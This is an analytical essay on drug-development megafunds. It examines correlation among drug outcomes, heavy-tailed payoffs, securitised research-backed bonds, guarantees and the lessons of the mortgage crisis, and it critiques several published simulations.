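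Companies are also crowding onto the same targets. The full database has 47,546 drugs with a known target but only 3,464 targets, an average of 13.7 drugs per target. Among drugs that entered phase 1 in a given year, the average rose from 1.04 in 1998 to 1.99 in 2023. These drugs also became less evenly spread across targets. The Gini index, which is 0 when every target has the same number of drugs and approaches 1 when a few targets have nearly all of them, rose from 0.21 to 0.39. But the number of targets also grew, so a fund that wanted to avoid overlap had more to choose from.

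### Why bigger pools seemed to earn more

Conter and Ion also built imaginary portfolios by drawing projects at random from the record, 100,000 times for each portfolio size. They measured approvals per billion dollars of trial costs rather than profit. The chance of no approval was 79% with one drug and under 1% with 20. The standard deviation of approvals per billion dollars fell by 70%, while the average rose from 0.57 to 1.05. That rise seems to contradict the rule that pooling leaves the expected return unchanged.

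The increase comes from averaging ratios. Suppose five drugs enter trials and one succeeds. Each failure costs $100 million because it stops early, while the success costs $400 million. If five separate funds own one drug each, four have no approvals per billion dollars and the fifth has 2.5, for an average of 0.5. If one fund owns all five, it has one approval for $800 million, or 1.25 per billion. Total spending and the number of approvals are the same in both cases. The average across separate funds is lower because it gives each $100 million failure as much weight as the $400 million success.

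Conter and Ion acknowledge in a footnote that they report a mean of ratios, and that the ratio of the means would not vary with portfolio size. In their data, that ratio is about 1.06 approvals per billion dollars, whether a portfolio holds one drug or a hundred. They still present the near doubling as a key finding and conclude that larger portfolios use capital more efficiently. Averaging ratios also explains why their reported gain from moving to 20 drugs grew from 14% for projects that started in 1998 to 115% for those that started in 2013.

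Averaging ratios probably also explains the falling expected returns in the ovarian cancer simulations. When correlation is high, projects tend to succeed together, so a fund with many successes has also paid for many expensive late trials. Its return per dollar is lower than it would be if the same successes were spread across funds whose other drugs failed cheaply.

### Can one historical record reveal correlation?

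Random draws from a single fixed record can't account for the correlation between drugs, although Conter and Ion argue that drawing from real outcomes allows them to do so. If 20.8% of the projects in a large record won approval, the first project drawn has a 20.8% chance of being a success, and the second has almost exactly the same chance whether or not the first was one. Random selection scatters any clusters of successes in the record, much as shuffling a deck scatters red cards that started out together.

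Their results fit this explanation. The number of approvals had a standard deviation of 0.41 for one drug and 1.81 for 20. If the drugs were independent, the figure for 20 would be 0.41 × √20, or 1.83 (1.815 without rounding the 0.41). These figures show no trace of correlation, even though their regression found plenty among drugs with the same target. A portfolio of 100 independent drugs would still have a volatility of about 0.17, close to the 0.18 they take as a sign that correlation limits diversification.

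The same problem affects their conclusion that correlations have fallen over time. They base it on the variance of approvals in 20-drug portfolios, which dropped from 4.79 for projects that started in 1998 to 2.85 for those that started in 2013. If projects were independent, the variance would be 20p(1 − p), where p is the approval rate, and the reported figures are within 1% of this in every year. The variance fell because the approval rate fell, from 40% to 17%.

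Liang and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with 9,255 venture capital deals. They estimated joint success by sampling pairs of deals from one record. Among Californian companies, both deals succeeded in 2.10% of pairs, almost the same as the 2.09% that independence implies at their 14.45% success rate. For founders who had started a company before, both succeeded in 9.90% of pairs, slightly less than the 10.5% that independence implies. But the model gave these founders an average success rate of about 17% instead of the 32% in the data. At 17%, two independent deals would both succeed only about 3% of the time, so the gap between 3% and 9.9% can appear as correlation in the model even though it comes from the low assumed rate.

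Comparing years is a better test, since something that hurts all drugs at once should lower a whole year's approval rate. For projects in Conter and Ion's data that started between 2003 and 2013, the yearly rate varied by about two percentage points around an average of 15%. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.003 between project outcomes. The true figure may well be higher, because projects that start in neighbouring years mostly overlap, so a bad year for regulation or funding would affect projects from several starting years together. Earlier years had much higher approval rates, perhaps partly because companies had less obligation to disclose failed trials.

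### Portfolios built from clusters

The most useful simulation in Conter and Ion keeps drugs with the same target together, which preserves any correlation between their actual results. They picked a target at random, included every drug aimed at it that had started development that year, and repeated this until the portfolio had 20 drugs.

These portfolios were more volatile than portfolios of randomly chosen drugs in all 16 years, by 11% to 52%, and by about a quarter in a typical year. Average approvals per billion dollars were lower in nine of the years and higher in seven. Part of the difference may come from the selection method, since choosing among targets gives rare ones more weight than choosing among drugs. Taken at face value, a quarter more volatility means that 20 clustered drugs provide about as much diversification as 13 randomly chosen ones. Conter and Ion note that real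 companies' portfolios look more like the clustered ones, because the expertise needed for one target doesn't transfer easily to another.

The same-target correlation of 0.22 gives a rough idea of how well a megafund would diversify. If drugs with different targets were independent, a fund with 150 drugs, ten for each of 15 targets, would diversify as well as 50 independent drugs. With two drugs per target, it would diversify as well as 123, and with all 150 on one target, only as well as four or five. But risks shared across targets matter more as the fund grows. In the 15-target fund, an outcome correlation of just 0.02 between drugs with different targets would cut the effective number of independent drugs from 50 to 26.

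## What if a few projects produce nearly all the value?

The 150-drug example assumes that every success is worth the same $12.3 billion, but real successes vary enormously. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* covers 99 approved cancer drugs, whose 2017 sales ranged from $1.8 million for topotecan to $8.2 billion for lenalidomide, with a median of $435 million. So even a fund whose drugs work may need one of them to sell extremely well.

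### The Pareto distribution

Economists often describe payoffs like these with the *Pareto distribution*. If m is the smallest possible payoff, the chance that a payoff exceeds x is:

(m/x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large payoffs become rare, and a lower α makes extreme payoffs more common. If α is 3, payoffs above $2 billion are one-eighth as common as payoffs above $1 billion. If α is 1, they are half as common, and payoffs above $10 billion are a tenth as common.

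To see what this does to a pool, consider the largest of N payoffs. It will typically be a payoff with about a 1-in-N chance of occurring. Setting (m/x)^α equal to 1/N gives x = m × N^(1/α), so the largest payoff grows in proportion to N^(1/α). The ordinary ups and downs of the total grow in proportion to √N. Which of these grows faster depends on α:

- If α is above 2, √N grows faster. The variance is finite, and volatility falls as 1/√N, as it does when every success pays the same.
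- If α is between 1 and 2, the largest payoff dominates. The average payoff is finite but the variance is infinite. Dividing N^(1/α) by N shows that the spread of the pool's average shrinks only as N^−(1−1/α).
- If α is 1 or below, even the average is infinite, so a growing pool has no stable value to settle toward.

"Spread" here means the typical distance from the average, since the standard deviation doesn't exist when α is below 2.

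| α | Spread left after pooling 150 projects | Projects needed to cut the spread to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 8% | 150 |
| 1.5 | 19% | about 1,800 |
| 1.1 | 63% | about 930 billion |
| 1 or below | no finite average | no number is enough |

These figures come from a rule for very large pools, and real pools reduce risk less. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated how quickly the average distance from the mean shrinks in pools of ordinary size. His results imply that with 100 projects and an α of 1.5, about 29% of that distance remains, compared with 22% under the rule. Even with an α of 3, about 15% remains, although the standard deviation falls to exactly 10%.

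### Patents, startups and drugs

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations. The top 10% of each set captured between 48% and 93% of the total returns. They concluded that even a large number of projects leaves substantial variability that a portfolio can't remove. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, give the details, including estimates of α for roughly the most valuable quarter of each set:

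| Data | Number | Share of value in the top 10% | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-owned patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| American-owned patents filed in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patent licences at six universities | 350–466 a year | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Startups, Venture Economics | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Startups, Horsley Keogh | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
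| Technology companies after listing | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Drugs launched in the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| Drugs launched in 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Only the drugs have an α above 1. But the estimate for the later drugs is based on just 17 drugs, so its standard error is about 0.5, and the true value could easily be below 1 or close to 2. The German and American patent owners all thought their patents worth renewing for the full term, so the patent figures describe how unequal successes are and leave out the failures.

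The economist William Nordhaus made a similar argument about patents in a 1989 comment on Griliches's *Patents* (1989), which examined a fall in the number of US patents granted. According to Neumann, a venture investor who teaches at Columbia University, Nordhaus put the power-law exponent for patent returns between 1.3 and 1.7. Neumann's exponents describe the probability density and are one higher than α. If Nordhaus used the same convention, α would be 0.3 to 0.7, close to most of the later patent estimates. If a few patents hold most of the value, the number of patents is a poor guide to how much invention is happening.

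But the Pareto distribution may not be the right curve. In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (1997), Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, fitted the German patent data better. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen challenged that conclusion for the most valuable patents, using statistical methods designed for rare extremes. The dispute matters in principle because a lognormal distribution always has a finite variance, so a large enough pool will eventually diversify in the ordinary way. It matters less for a real fund because, as Taleb shows, a lognormal distribution with a high variance behaves much like a power law in pools of practical size.

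Later venture capital data come from much larger samples. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) draws on several, including one of more than 27,000 investments made from 2009 to 2018, and fits a power law with an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the stake. The exponent must be for the density, which makes α about 1.05. If α itself were 2.05, the average investment would have returned only 68 cents on the dollar. Neumann puts α for startups just under 1. These estimates agree fairly well with the ones from 2000, but they can't hold for payoffs of every size. An α of 1.05 with that minimum implies an average return of more than seven times the stake, which is implausibly high for venture capital as a whole.

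Drug revenues look less extreme. Tendler, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Market Trajectories*, collected American sales for 391 drugs launched between 2000 and 2023. Peak annual sales had a mean of $1.13 billion, a median of $462 million and a maximum of $15.1 billion. The distribution was roughly lognormal. The sample included only drugs with at least five years of sales data, which probably leaves out some of the worst commercial failures.

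These data help settle an older disagreement about α for drugs. Sornette's *Economy of Scales in R&D with Block-Busters* put it at about 2/3, using the same studies from which Scherer and colleagues got 1.22 and 1.36. With an α of 2/3, the best-selling drug should account for about a third of all sales, however many drugs there are. In Tendler and colleagues' data, the top drug's peak sales are 3.4% of the total. An infinite average therefore seems very unlikely for drugs, though the possibility remains a useful warning for patents and startups.

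### Missing the winner

Suppose a project costs $1 million. It has a 10% chance of paying $10 million and a 0.5% chance of paying $400 million, and otherwise pays nothing. The expected payoff is $3 million, of which $2 million comes from the rare $400 million win. A fund with 20 of these projects has a 90% chance of missing that win, and the funds that miss it only break even on average. The median fund just gets its money back, even though the average payoff across all funds is three times the cost. The chance of missing the $400 million win is still 61% with 100 projects, and falls to about 8% with 500.

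Scherer and colleagues found something similar in the stock market. They calculated the return on $1,000 invested in each of 110 venture-backed technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995, the portfolio would have been worth $534,580, about 6.5% more than the same money in the NASDAQ index. Adobe alone would have accounted for $77,565 of that, and the other 109 companies would have finished 8% behind the index. Scherer and colleagues had also overlooked Microsoft, which belonged in the sample. Including it would have put the portfolio 31% ahead of the index.

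Investors may be unable to avoid this problem by picking the winners, because extreme differences can arise by luck alone. Scherer and colleagues simulated 100 identical companies whose values grew by about 1% a month on average, with random variation similar to that of real technology shares. After ten years, the top ten companies held 67% of the total value. Since all the companies were identical at the start, an investor could not have known which ones to buy.

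Larger pools can appear to be better at research because small pools usually miss the biggest winners. Sornette calculates that when α is below 1, the typical revenue per project grows in proportion to N^(1/α−1). With an α of 2/3, a company with four times as many projects would typically earn twice as much from each. Sornette's name for this, an economy of scale, is misleading because merging two companies doesn't change their total revenue. The merged company is just more likely to own the winner than either company was alone.

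### Why variance is a poor measure of risk here

Sornette and Zajdenweber point out in *Economic returns of research* that when the true variance is infinite, the variance measured from past results tends to keep rising as more results come in. They had no good data on research, so they used film revenues, for which α was about 1.5. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took in $868 million, nearly forty times as much as the hundredth-ranked film. Film revenues are a loose stand-in for research returns, but the statistical problem is the same for any payoffs with an α that low.

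Even a finite variance can be very hard to measure. In the example with the $400 million win, the true standard deviation is about $28 million per project. An analyst who studied 100 past projects would have a 61% chance of seeing no $400 million win, and would then typically estimate the standard deviation at about $3 million.

Trying to reduce variance can also do harm. If the fund avoided every project capable of paying $400 million and kept only the chance of $10 million, its standard deviation per project would fall from $28 million to $3 million, but its expected payoff would fall from $3 million to $1 million. The fund would be far safer as measured by standard deviation, but its investors would give up all their expected profit. Taleb prefers to use the average distance from the mean, which is finite whenever α is above 1 and is less distorted by one extreme result. The chance of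 losing money is probably even more useful to an investor, since it doesn't count a huge gain as a risk.

### Do limits on payoffs restore diversification?

Every project's payoff is limited. A drug, for example, has a limited number of patients, its patent expires, and its owner may sell it before anyone knows how well it will do. This cap on payoffs makes the variance finite, so volatility falls as 1/√N again. But if the cap is high, the variance can still be so large that even a large portfolio remains risky.

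*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* puts the highest venture capital returns of the past two decades at between 50 and 1,000 times the stake. With an α of 1.05 and returns capped at 50 times the stake, a fund with 150 independent investments would have a volatility of about 22% of its expected payoff. With a cap of 1,000 times, volatility would be 68%, and the fund would need about 1,500 investments to bring it back to 22%. Diversification reduces risk in both cases, but an investor has to know the largest possible return to say by how much.

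For drugs, the sales data allow a more direct test. Let c be the standard deviation of the payoff among successful projects, divided by their average payoff. The pool's volatility, as a fraction of its expected payoff, is then:

√((1 − p + c²)/(pN))

When every success pays the same, c is zero and this formula reduces to the one for fixed payoffs. In the data from Tendler and colleagues, c is about 1.65. If payoffs vary as much as peak sales do, the volatility of the 150-drug fund rises from 36% of its expected payoff to 70%. It is then only as diversified as a fund of 39 drugs with equal payoffs. Getting back to 36% would take about 580 drugs, at a cost of $116 billion. If the payoffs are lognormal, the chance that the 150-drug fund loses money rises from 1.8% to roughly 12%. This loss of diversification is serious, but much smaller than the loss an α of 1.1 would cause.

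A limit on revenue, such as patent expiry, reduces the skew only if it takes a larger fraction of value from the winners than from other drugs. *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare* reports that sales in years 10 to 13 provided 27% of the 13-year value of top-selling small-molecule drugs (conventional chemical drugs) and 33% of the value of top-selling biologics (drugs made from living cells). Losing those sales would greatly reduce what the drugs earn, but if every drug lost the same fraction of its value, neither c nor the benefit of pooling would change.

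Competition might make returns less concentrated, since lucrative markets attract rivals. Scherer and colleagues simulated this too, starting from markets of very unequal size. When market size did not affect the number of rivals or the speed of obsolescence, the top tenth of first entrants took 45–55% of the profits, and α was between 1.1 and 1.3. When larger markets had more rivals and faster obsolescence, the top tenth took only 26–30%, and α rose to between 2.2 and 2.5, high enough for ordinary diversification to work. But the real drugs in their data, with 48–55% of the value in the top tenth, look much more like the simulations without this effect.

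Selling early is more promising. Suppose that ten drugs look equally good after phase 2, and that one will be worth $10 billion and the others nothing. A fund that owns one of them can keep it for a 10% chance of $10 billion or, if buyers pay the expected value, sell it for a guaranteed $1 billion. The 2012 example already assumes a sale in year 10, so its payoffs would vary with buyers' forecasts rather than with the drugs' actual revenue. The 150 drugs would then reduce risk as much as a pool of 39 to 150 drugs with equal payoffs, depending on how much the forecasts differed from drug to drug.

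Buyers take on the remaining uncertainty, though, and may want a discount for it. If they paid 20% less than the expected value, the fund's expected return would fall from 11.9% to 9.4% a year.

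## How can a pool of long shots borrow money?

Drug developers rarely borrow. Conter and Ion give the usual explanation, which is that developers have little to offer as security and know far more about their drugs than lenders do. The low odds of success are also a problem, because a company whose only drug has a 5% chance of success will default on any loan, however small, 95% of the time. A large pool of such drugs will probably produce something to sell, so it can promise lenders part of the proceeds.

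### Securitisation, step by step

Fernandez and colleagues proposed that megafunds borrow through *securitisation*, which means selling investors claims on a pool of assets. Banks have long done this with mortgages, car loans and credit card debt. For research projects it would work like this:

1. The organisers set up a separate legal entity, known as a special-purpose vehicle, whose only business is to own the projects and pay investors from what they earn. Lenders have a claim on the projects but not on the organisers' other property.
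2. The entity raises money by selling securities in several classes, or *tranches*. Senior bonds pay the least interest and come first in the order of repayment. Junior bonds pay more and come next. Equity comes last.
3. The entity buys stakes in the projects and keeps some of the money as a cash reserve.
4. As results come in, it drops the failures and sells the successes. In each period it pays its expenses, then the senior lenders, then the junior lenders.
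5. At the end of its life it sells the remaining projects, repays any remaining debt and gives the rest to the owners.

Suppose that in one year the fund owes $60 million to senior lenders and $40 million to junior lenders. If it has $80 million, the senior lenders get their $60 million, the junior lenders get $20 million, and the owners get nothing. If it has $150 million, it pays both groups in full and has $50 million left over. Finance people call this order of payment a waterfall, because cash spills over from each tranche to the one below.

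Similar bonds already existed for drugs on the market. In 2007 DRI Capital, a Canadian investment company, issued $356 million of bonds backed by royalties on Enbrel, Remicade and other products. Fernandez and colleagues proposed bonds, called research-backed obligations, that would be backed by projects that are still experiments.

An experimental drug may earn nothing for years, but most bonds pay interest from the start, so the fund draws on its cash reserve in the meantime. In the 2012 simulations, the fund set aside enough for two half-yearly interest payments and its expected trial costs. Holding this reserve was expensive because the cash earned 1% a year while the fund paid 5% or 8% to borrow. Montazerhodjat, Frishkopf and Lo (2015), in *Financing Drug Discovery via Dynamic Leverage*, suggest starting mostly with equity and adding debt as the drugs mature and begin to bring in cash,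 so that the risk of default stays about the same.

Lenders also want a warning before the money runs out. An *interest coverage test* compares the fund's available cash with the interest it owes. The 2012 simulations required at least twice as much cash as interest for the senior bonds, so a fund that owed $31 million of senior interest for a half-year would need about $62 million. In the version that Lo and Siah simulated, a fund that fails the test must sell drugs until it passes, and a drug that has done well in one trial must wait to start the next if paying for that trial would leave too little cash. A sale takes a year in these models, so the warning has to come early. The test protects lenders at the owners' expense, since the fund may have to sell a promising drug too soon or leave it idle while its patent runs down.

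### The 2012 bond example

Fernandez and colleagues showed how much a pool might borrow by returning to their 150 drugs, which cost $30 billion in total. The fund issues zero-coupon bonds, which pay no interest along the way and a single lump sum at the end. It promises lenders $24.6 billion in year 10, exactly the value of two successful drugs, so it defaults if it has fewer than two successes. If the projects are independent, the chance of that is:

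0.95¹⁵⁰ + 150 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁴⁹ = 0.4%

This is close to the ten-year default rate from 1920 to 2010 of bonds that the rating agency Moody's gave its top rating, Aaa. (Stein, one of the three authors, was also a managing director at Moody's Corporation, as the paper discloses.) Aaa company bonds yielded 3.85% in February 2012. At that yield, lenders would pay $24.6 billion / 1.0385¹⁰, or about $16.8 billion, for the promise. The owners would put up the other $13.2 billion.

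Fernandez and colleagues calculate that the owners would have an expected return of 21.5% a year and a volatility of 78.9%, compared with 11.9% and 34.6% without debt. Volatility rises because nearly all the swings in the value of a $30 billion fund now fall on $13.2 billion of equity. The 21.5% looks like a mistake. It assumes the owners' $13.2 billion grows to $92 billion, the expected value of all the successful drugs, but $24.6 billion of that belongs to the lenders. The owners' expected share is about $68 billion, a return of 17.8% a year. Fagnan and colleagues gave this lower figure when they repeated the example in 2013.

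Debt also makes the owners more likely to lose money. They need four successes to recover their investment instead of three, which raises their chance of falling short from 1.8% to 5.5%.

Even if the projects are independent, the lenders' 0.4% risk of default is sensitive to the sale price. Two successes cover the debt only if each drug sells for the full $12.3 billion. At $12.2 billion each, the fund would need three successes to pay in full, and the chance of default would rise to 1.8%, although lenders would lose very little if exactly two projects succeeded.

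### What correlation does to the bond

Fernandez and colleagues say plainly that they assumed independence for convenience. It is easy to check how much the bond depends on it by giving the projects correlated hidden scores, as in the earlier examples. In the simplest version, a *one-factor normal model*, all the scores share a single common component, z. If the correlation between hidden scores is ρ, and a project's overall chance of success is p, its chance of success for a given z is:

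Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + z√ρ) / √(1 − ρ))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Once z is known, the projects are independent, so the chance of default can be calculated for each value of z and then averaged over the bell curve.

Take p = 5% and ρ = 0.2. If z is 1, conditions are good, each drug has a 9% chance and the fund can expect 13 or 14 successes. If z is −1, each drug has a chance of just under 1%, and the fund defaults more often than not. Luck is worse than that about one time in six. Averaging over all values of z gives these results, assuming that lenders still pay $16.8 billion:

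| | Independent | Hidden correlation 0.1 | Hidden correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no successes | 0.05% | 3% | 10% |
| Chance that the bond defaults | 0.4% | 10% | 21% |
| Lenders' expected annual return | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Chance that owners lose money | 5.5% | 27% | 40% |
| Owners' expected annual return | 17.8% | 18.1% | 18.4% |

With a hidden correlation of 0.2, a bond that looked as safe as any company's debt defaults about one time in five. The owners also lose money far more often, but their expected return rises slightly because the drugs are worth $92 billion on average in every column, so whatever the lenders lose on average, the owners gain. People who organise such a fund and own its equity therefore have little reason to look hard for correlation. To get an expected return of 3.85%, lenders who knew about the correlation would pay only about $14.2 billion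 for the same promised repayment, a yield of 5.6%. They would presumably want a higher yield still to compensate for the risk.

Dividing the debt into tranches doesn't solve this. Suppose the fund splits its promised repayment into a senior bond and a junior bond of $12.3 billion each. The senior bond, which investors buy for its safety, defaults only if no project succeeds. The chance of that is 1 in 2,200 if the projects are independent, but a hidden correlation of 0.2 raises it more than 200-fold, to 1 in 10. The junior bond's chance of default rises by a smaller factor, about fifty, from 0.4% to 21%.

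This fund also couldn't make its debt safe by borrowing less. If all 150 drugs fail, it can't repay even a tiny loan unless it has kept cash aside. Cho, Sorets and colleagues (2025), in *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*, simulated a smaller fund with the same problem. It pays half the cost of testing 20 treatments for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in exchange for royalties. Each treatment has a 15% chance of success, so if they were independent, all 20 would fail about 4% of the time. The simulations assumed correlations (apparently between hidden scores) of 0.2 for most pairs and 0.8 for the most similar ones, and all 20 treatments failed in 22% of them. Their fund doesn't borrow, but they suggest that investors who want less risk could finance several such trials at once and securitise the combined income.

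More projects help, but the number needed grows quickly as the correlation rises. Fagnan and colleagues calculated that with a hidden correlation of 10% in their model, the fund would need 600 projects and $120 billion to bring the chance of fewer than two successes back to 0.4%. With a hidden correlation of 20%, it would need about 3,000 projects and $600 billion. The larger funds would still have only $16.8 billion of debt, which provides 56% of the money for the original fund, 14% for the fund with 600 projects and less than 3% for the fund with 3,000.

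### The cancer megafund simulations

The bond example leaves out much of what a real fund would do, such as dropping failures early and selling drugs partway through testing. Fernandez and colleagues built a more detailed simulation of funds for cancer drugs. They merged two databases with more than 2,000 compounds and, after removing duplicates and incomplete records, kept 733 that had entered human trials between January 1990 and January 2011. From these they estimated the chance that a drug would advance, stay in the same phase or fail over six months. For example, a drug in phase 2 had a 6.7% chance of moving to phase 3 in that time and an 8.5% chance of failing.

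They simulated two funds, each 500,000 times. The early-stage fund buys 100 drugs that haven't entered human trials and 100 in phase 1, and sells them when they reach phase 2. The later-stage fund buys 100 drugs in phase 2 and develops them as far as approval. Both last about seven and a half years, which keeps the bonds shorter than if one fund had to carry a drug all the way. Fernandez and colleagues compared each fund with one that had the same amount of equity but no debt:

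| | Early-stage, with debt | Early-stage, no debt | Later-stage, with debt | Later-stage, no debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $15 billion | $6 billion |
| Senior bonds, paying 5% | $1.25 billion | none | $6 billion | none |
| Junior bonds, paying 8% | $1.25 billion | none | $3 billion | none |
| Equity | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
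| Drugs bought | 200 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Senior lenders repaid in full | 99.9% | – | 99.9% | – |
| Junior lenders repaid in full | 99.1% | – | 99.4% | – |
| Owners' average annual return | 8.9% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| Chance that owners lose money | 20% | 17% | 10% | 17% |
| Chance of more than 15% a year | 35% | 15% | 40% | 14% |

Lenders were nearly always repaid, and borrowing raised the owners' average return in both cases. The later-stage fund did better partly because it held drugs through the steepest rise in their value, from an average of $82 million in phase 2 to $425 million in phase 3.

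The repayment rates depend on what was assumed to be correlated. Fernandez and colleagues assumed a pairwise correlation of 20% between the drugs' valuations, the prices at which the fund could sell them, but treated the trial results as independent. In their model, sale prices tend to fall together in bad times, but one drug's failure in trials doesn't make another's failure more likely.

That makes the number of successes unrealistically steady. In the early-stage fund, about 102 of the 200 drugs reached phase 2 on average. If each drug has roughly even odds and the results are independent, that number has a standard deviation of only about 7. With a hidden correlation of 0.2 between trial results, the standard deviation would be about 36, and it would not be unusual for a fund to end up with 60 drugs to sell. Lo and Siah's rare-disease simulations avoid this problem by correlating the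 trial results as well as the valuations.

### How much should a fund borrow?

The comparison with debt-free funds mixes two effects. Debt magnifies the owners' gains and losses, but here it also pays for more drugs, which improves diversification. The later-stage fund held 100 drugs with debt and 40 without it, which is probably why its owners were less likely to lose money with debt.

Cho, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Health of Nations Fund*, separate the effects by keeping the fund's size fixed. Their simulated fund has $12.5 billion. It spends $10.1 billion on drugs for eight kinds of disease, at every stage from the laboratory to phase 3, and $2.4 billion on royalties from 12 approved drugs, which help to pay the interest while the other drugs are still in trials. They ran it with different amounts of senior debt at 5%:

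| Share of capital borrowed | Owners' expected annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Chance of default | Drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.4% | 1.9% | 2.38 | 0% | 28.9 |
| 20% | 9.2% | 2.1% | 2.41 | 0% | 28.9 |
| 40% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 2.40 | 0% | 28.9 |
| 60% | 11.7% | 3.6% | 2.16 | 0.01% | 27.8 |
| 80% | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.09 | 0.44% | 23.4 |

Up to about 40%, debt mainly lets owners trade a steadier return for a higher one. Beyond that, their risk grows faster than their return. The most indebted fund also produces five or six fewer approved drugs from the same $12.5 billion, probably because interest and repayments use up cash that would otherwise have paid for trials. Default is far too rare to explain the difference. A charity that cares mainly about treatments would want much less debt than an investor who cares mainly about the return on equity.

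In all these simulations, debt raises the owners' return only because the projects earn more than the lenders charge. The margin was small in the 2012 funds, which returned 7.2% a year on average without debt, while the junior lenders were due 8%.

### Government guarantees

A government or charity can make the bonds safer by promising to repay lenders if the fund can't. Fernandez and colleagues argue that this stretches public money further than buying the bonds, since the guarantor pays only if the fund defaults. A guarantee protects lenders after the owners have lost everything, unlike first-loss capital, which absorbs losses before any other investor loses money.

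For the 150-drug example, Fagnan and colleagues calculated what it would cost on average to guarantee the whole $24.6 billion. With no successes the guarantor pays all of it, and with one success it pays half:

0.05% × $24.6 billion + 0.36% × $12.3 billion = about $57 million

That sum, due in ten years, is worth $46 million today at a discount rate of 2%, or 0.19% of the amount guaranteed.

They then added a guarantee of up to $1 billion to a $5 billion early-stage cancer fund. The guarantor charged no fee, and the fund didn't have to repay anything the guarantor paid out. In one version, the fund had $2 billion of senior bonds, $750 million of junior bonds and $2.25 billion of equity. The guarantee cut the chance of default from 0.49% to 0.003% for the senior bonds and from 2% to 0.39% for the junior ones, at an average cost of $10 million. In another version, which replaced the junior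 bonds with equity, the average cost was $800,000.

The guarantee cost $10 million on average, but the guarantor usually paid nothing. It paid $17 million or less in 98% of the simulations and at least $429 million in the worst 1%. The guarantee didn't change the owners' average return (8.9% in the first version and 9.6% in the second) because the simulation kept the interest rates fixed. In practice, a guaranteed fund could probably borrow at lower rates, and some of the public subsidy would then reach the owners.

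The low cost also depends on the trial results being independent. If the 150 drugs have a hidden correlation of 0.2, the average cost of guaranteeing the $24.6 billion rises from $57 million to about $3.8 billion. With costs discounted at 2%, that is an increase from 0.19% to about 13% of the amount guaranteed. A government that relied on the smaller figure could unknowingly commit itself to a very large subsidy.

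### The comparison with mortgage securities

Banks used the same structure for home loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Pools of mortgages backed senior bonds that rating agencies judged almost risk-free. Critics often say those ratings were based on too low a correlation between borrowers' defaults. While house prices were rising, people mostly defaulted for individual reasons, such as losing a job. When prices fell across the United States, many borrowers defaulted together, and top-rated bonds lost money. Research-backed obligations are open to the same objection, since their safety also depends on a model of how often projects fail together.

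In their 2012 paper, Fernandez and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully explained the crisis, and listed several causes that others had proposed, including low interest rates, the belief that house prices would keep rising, poor incentives and lax regulation. They drew three lessons for megafunds: models should rest on the science of each project as well as on past returns, valuations should follow current market prices, and regulators should strictly enforce rules on disclosure, credit analysis and who may buy the bonds. In 2015 Fernandez and colleagues added that investors should try out a range of assumptions and shouldn't let a model make their decisions. Scientific American's *Can Wall Street Financial "Wizardry" Foster Drug Innovation?* reports their view that poor governance, inadequate disclosure and shoddy sales practices had corrupted a technique meant to reduce risk.

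These precautions are sensible, but most of them don't address the risk of getting the correlation wrong. An honest seller who fully discloses a model with the wrong correlation will still sell a bond that is riskier than it looks. Only the lesson about science addresses this problem directly, and the 2012 simulation applied it only to a limited extent. It assumed the same correlation between the valuations of every pair of drugs, whatever their biology, and no correlation between their trial results.

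A better defence is that a recession doesn't make a molecule less effective, and one failed trial doesn't usually cause another, whereas a foreclosed house can lower the price of the house next door. Drugs with different targets may be close to independent, and a fund can limit how many it buys for each target. But it is hard to show this well enough to justify a top rating. A rating depends on rare, very bad outcomes, and two decades of data on 733 cancer drugs can't contain many of them. The drugs are also changing. Conter and Ion found that 65% of drugs in trials that began in 2023 had targets for which no drug had ever won approval, up from 32% in 1993. In 2026 the Health of Nations study by Cho and colleagues still named the lack of widely accepted default models as a possible reason why nobody had launched a pure biomedical megafund.

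Selling the drugs could also make their prices fall together for reasons unrelated to biology. If several megafunds failed their coverage tests in the same bad market, they would all have to offer drugs to the same few large companies. Prices would fall, causing more funds to fail their tests. Fernandez and colleagues expect the market for unfinished drugs to deepen as money flows in, and cite mortgage securities as a precedent. That precedent is awkward because buyers for many of those securities disappeared quickly in the financial crisis.

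Another parallel is that the seller may know which assets are bad. In *Cancer megafunds with in silico and in vitro validation*, Yang, Debonneuil and colleagues (2016) supposed that half of a fund's 150 projects are duds with no chance of success and the rest have a 10% chance, so the average is still 5%. The fund divides its projects among six legal entities, each with shares in 52 projects, and promises senior lenders 8.5% a year. If managers spread the duds evenly, the senior bonds default 6.5% of the time. If managers can identify the duds and pack most of them into three of the entities, the average default rate rises to 19.9%, and the rate in those three is about 39%.

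Yang and colleagues report that this trick raises the owners' return from 17.5% to 27.7% a year, but the higher figure seems to count successes from projects that can't succeed. Their formula implies a gain of about one percentage point. Managers who own some of the equity still profit at the lenders' expense. If all 150 projects were in a single entity, the managers couldn't put the duds in a separate one, and the senior bonds would default only 1.6% of the time.

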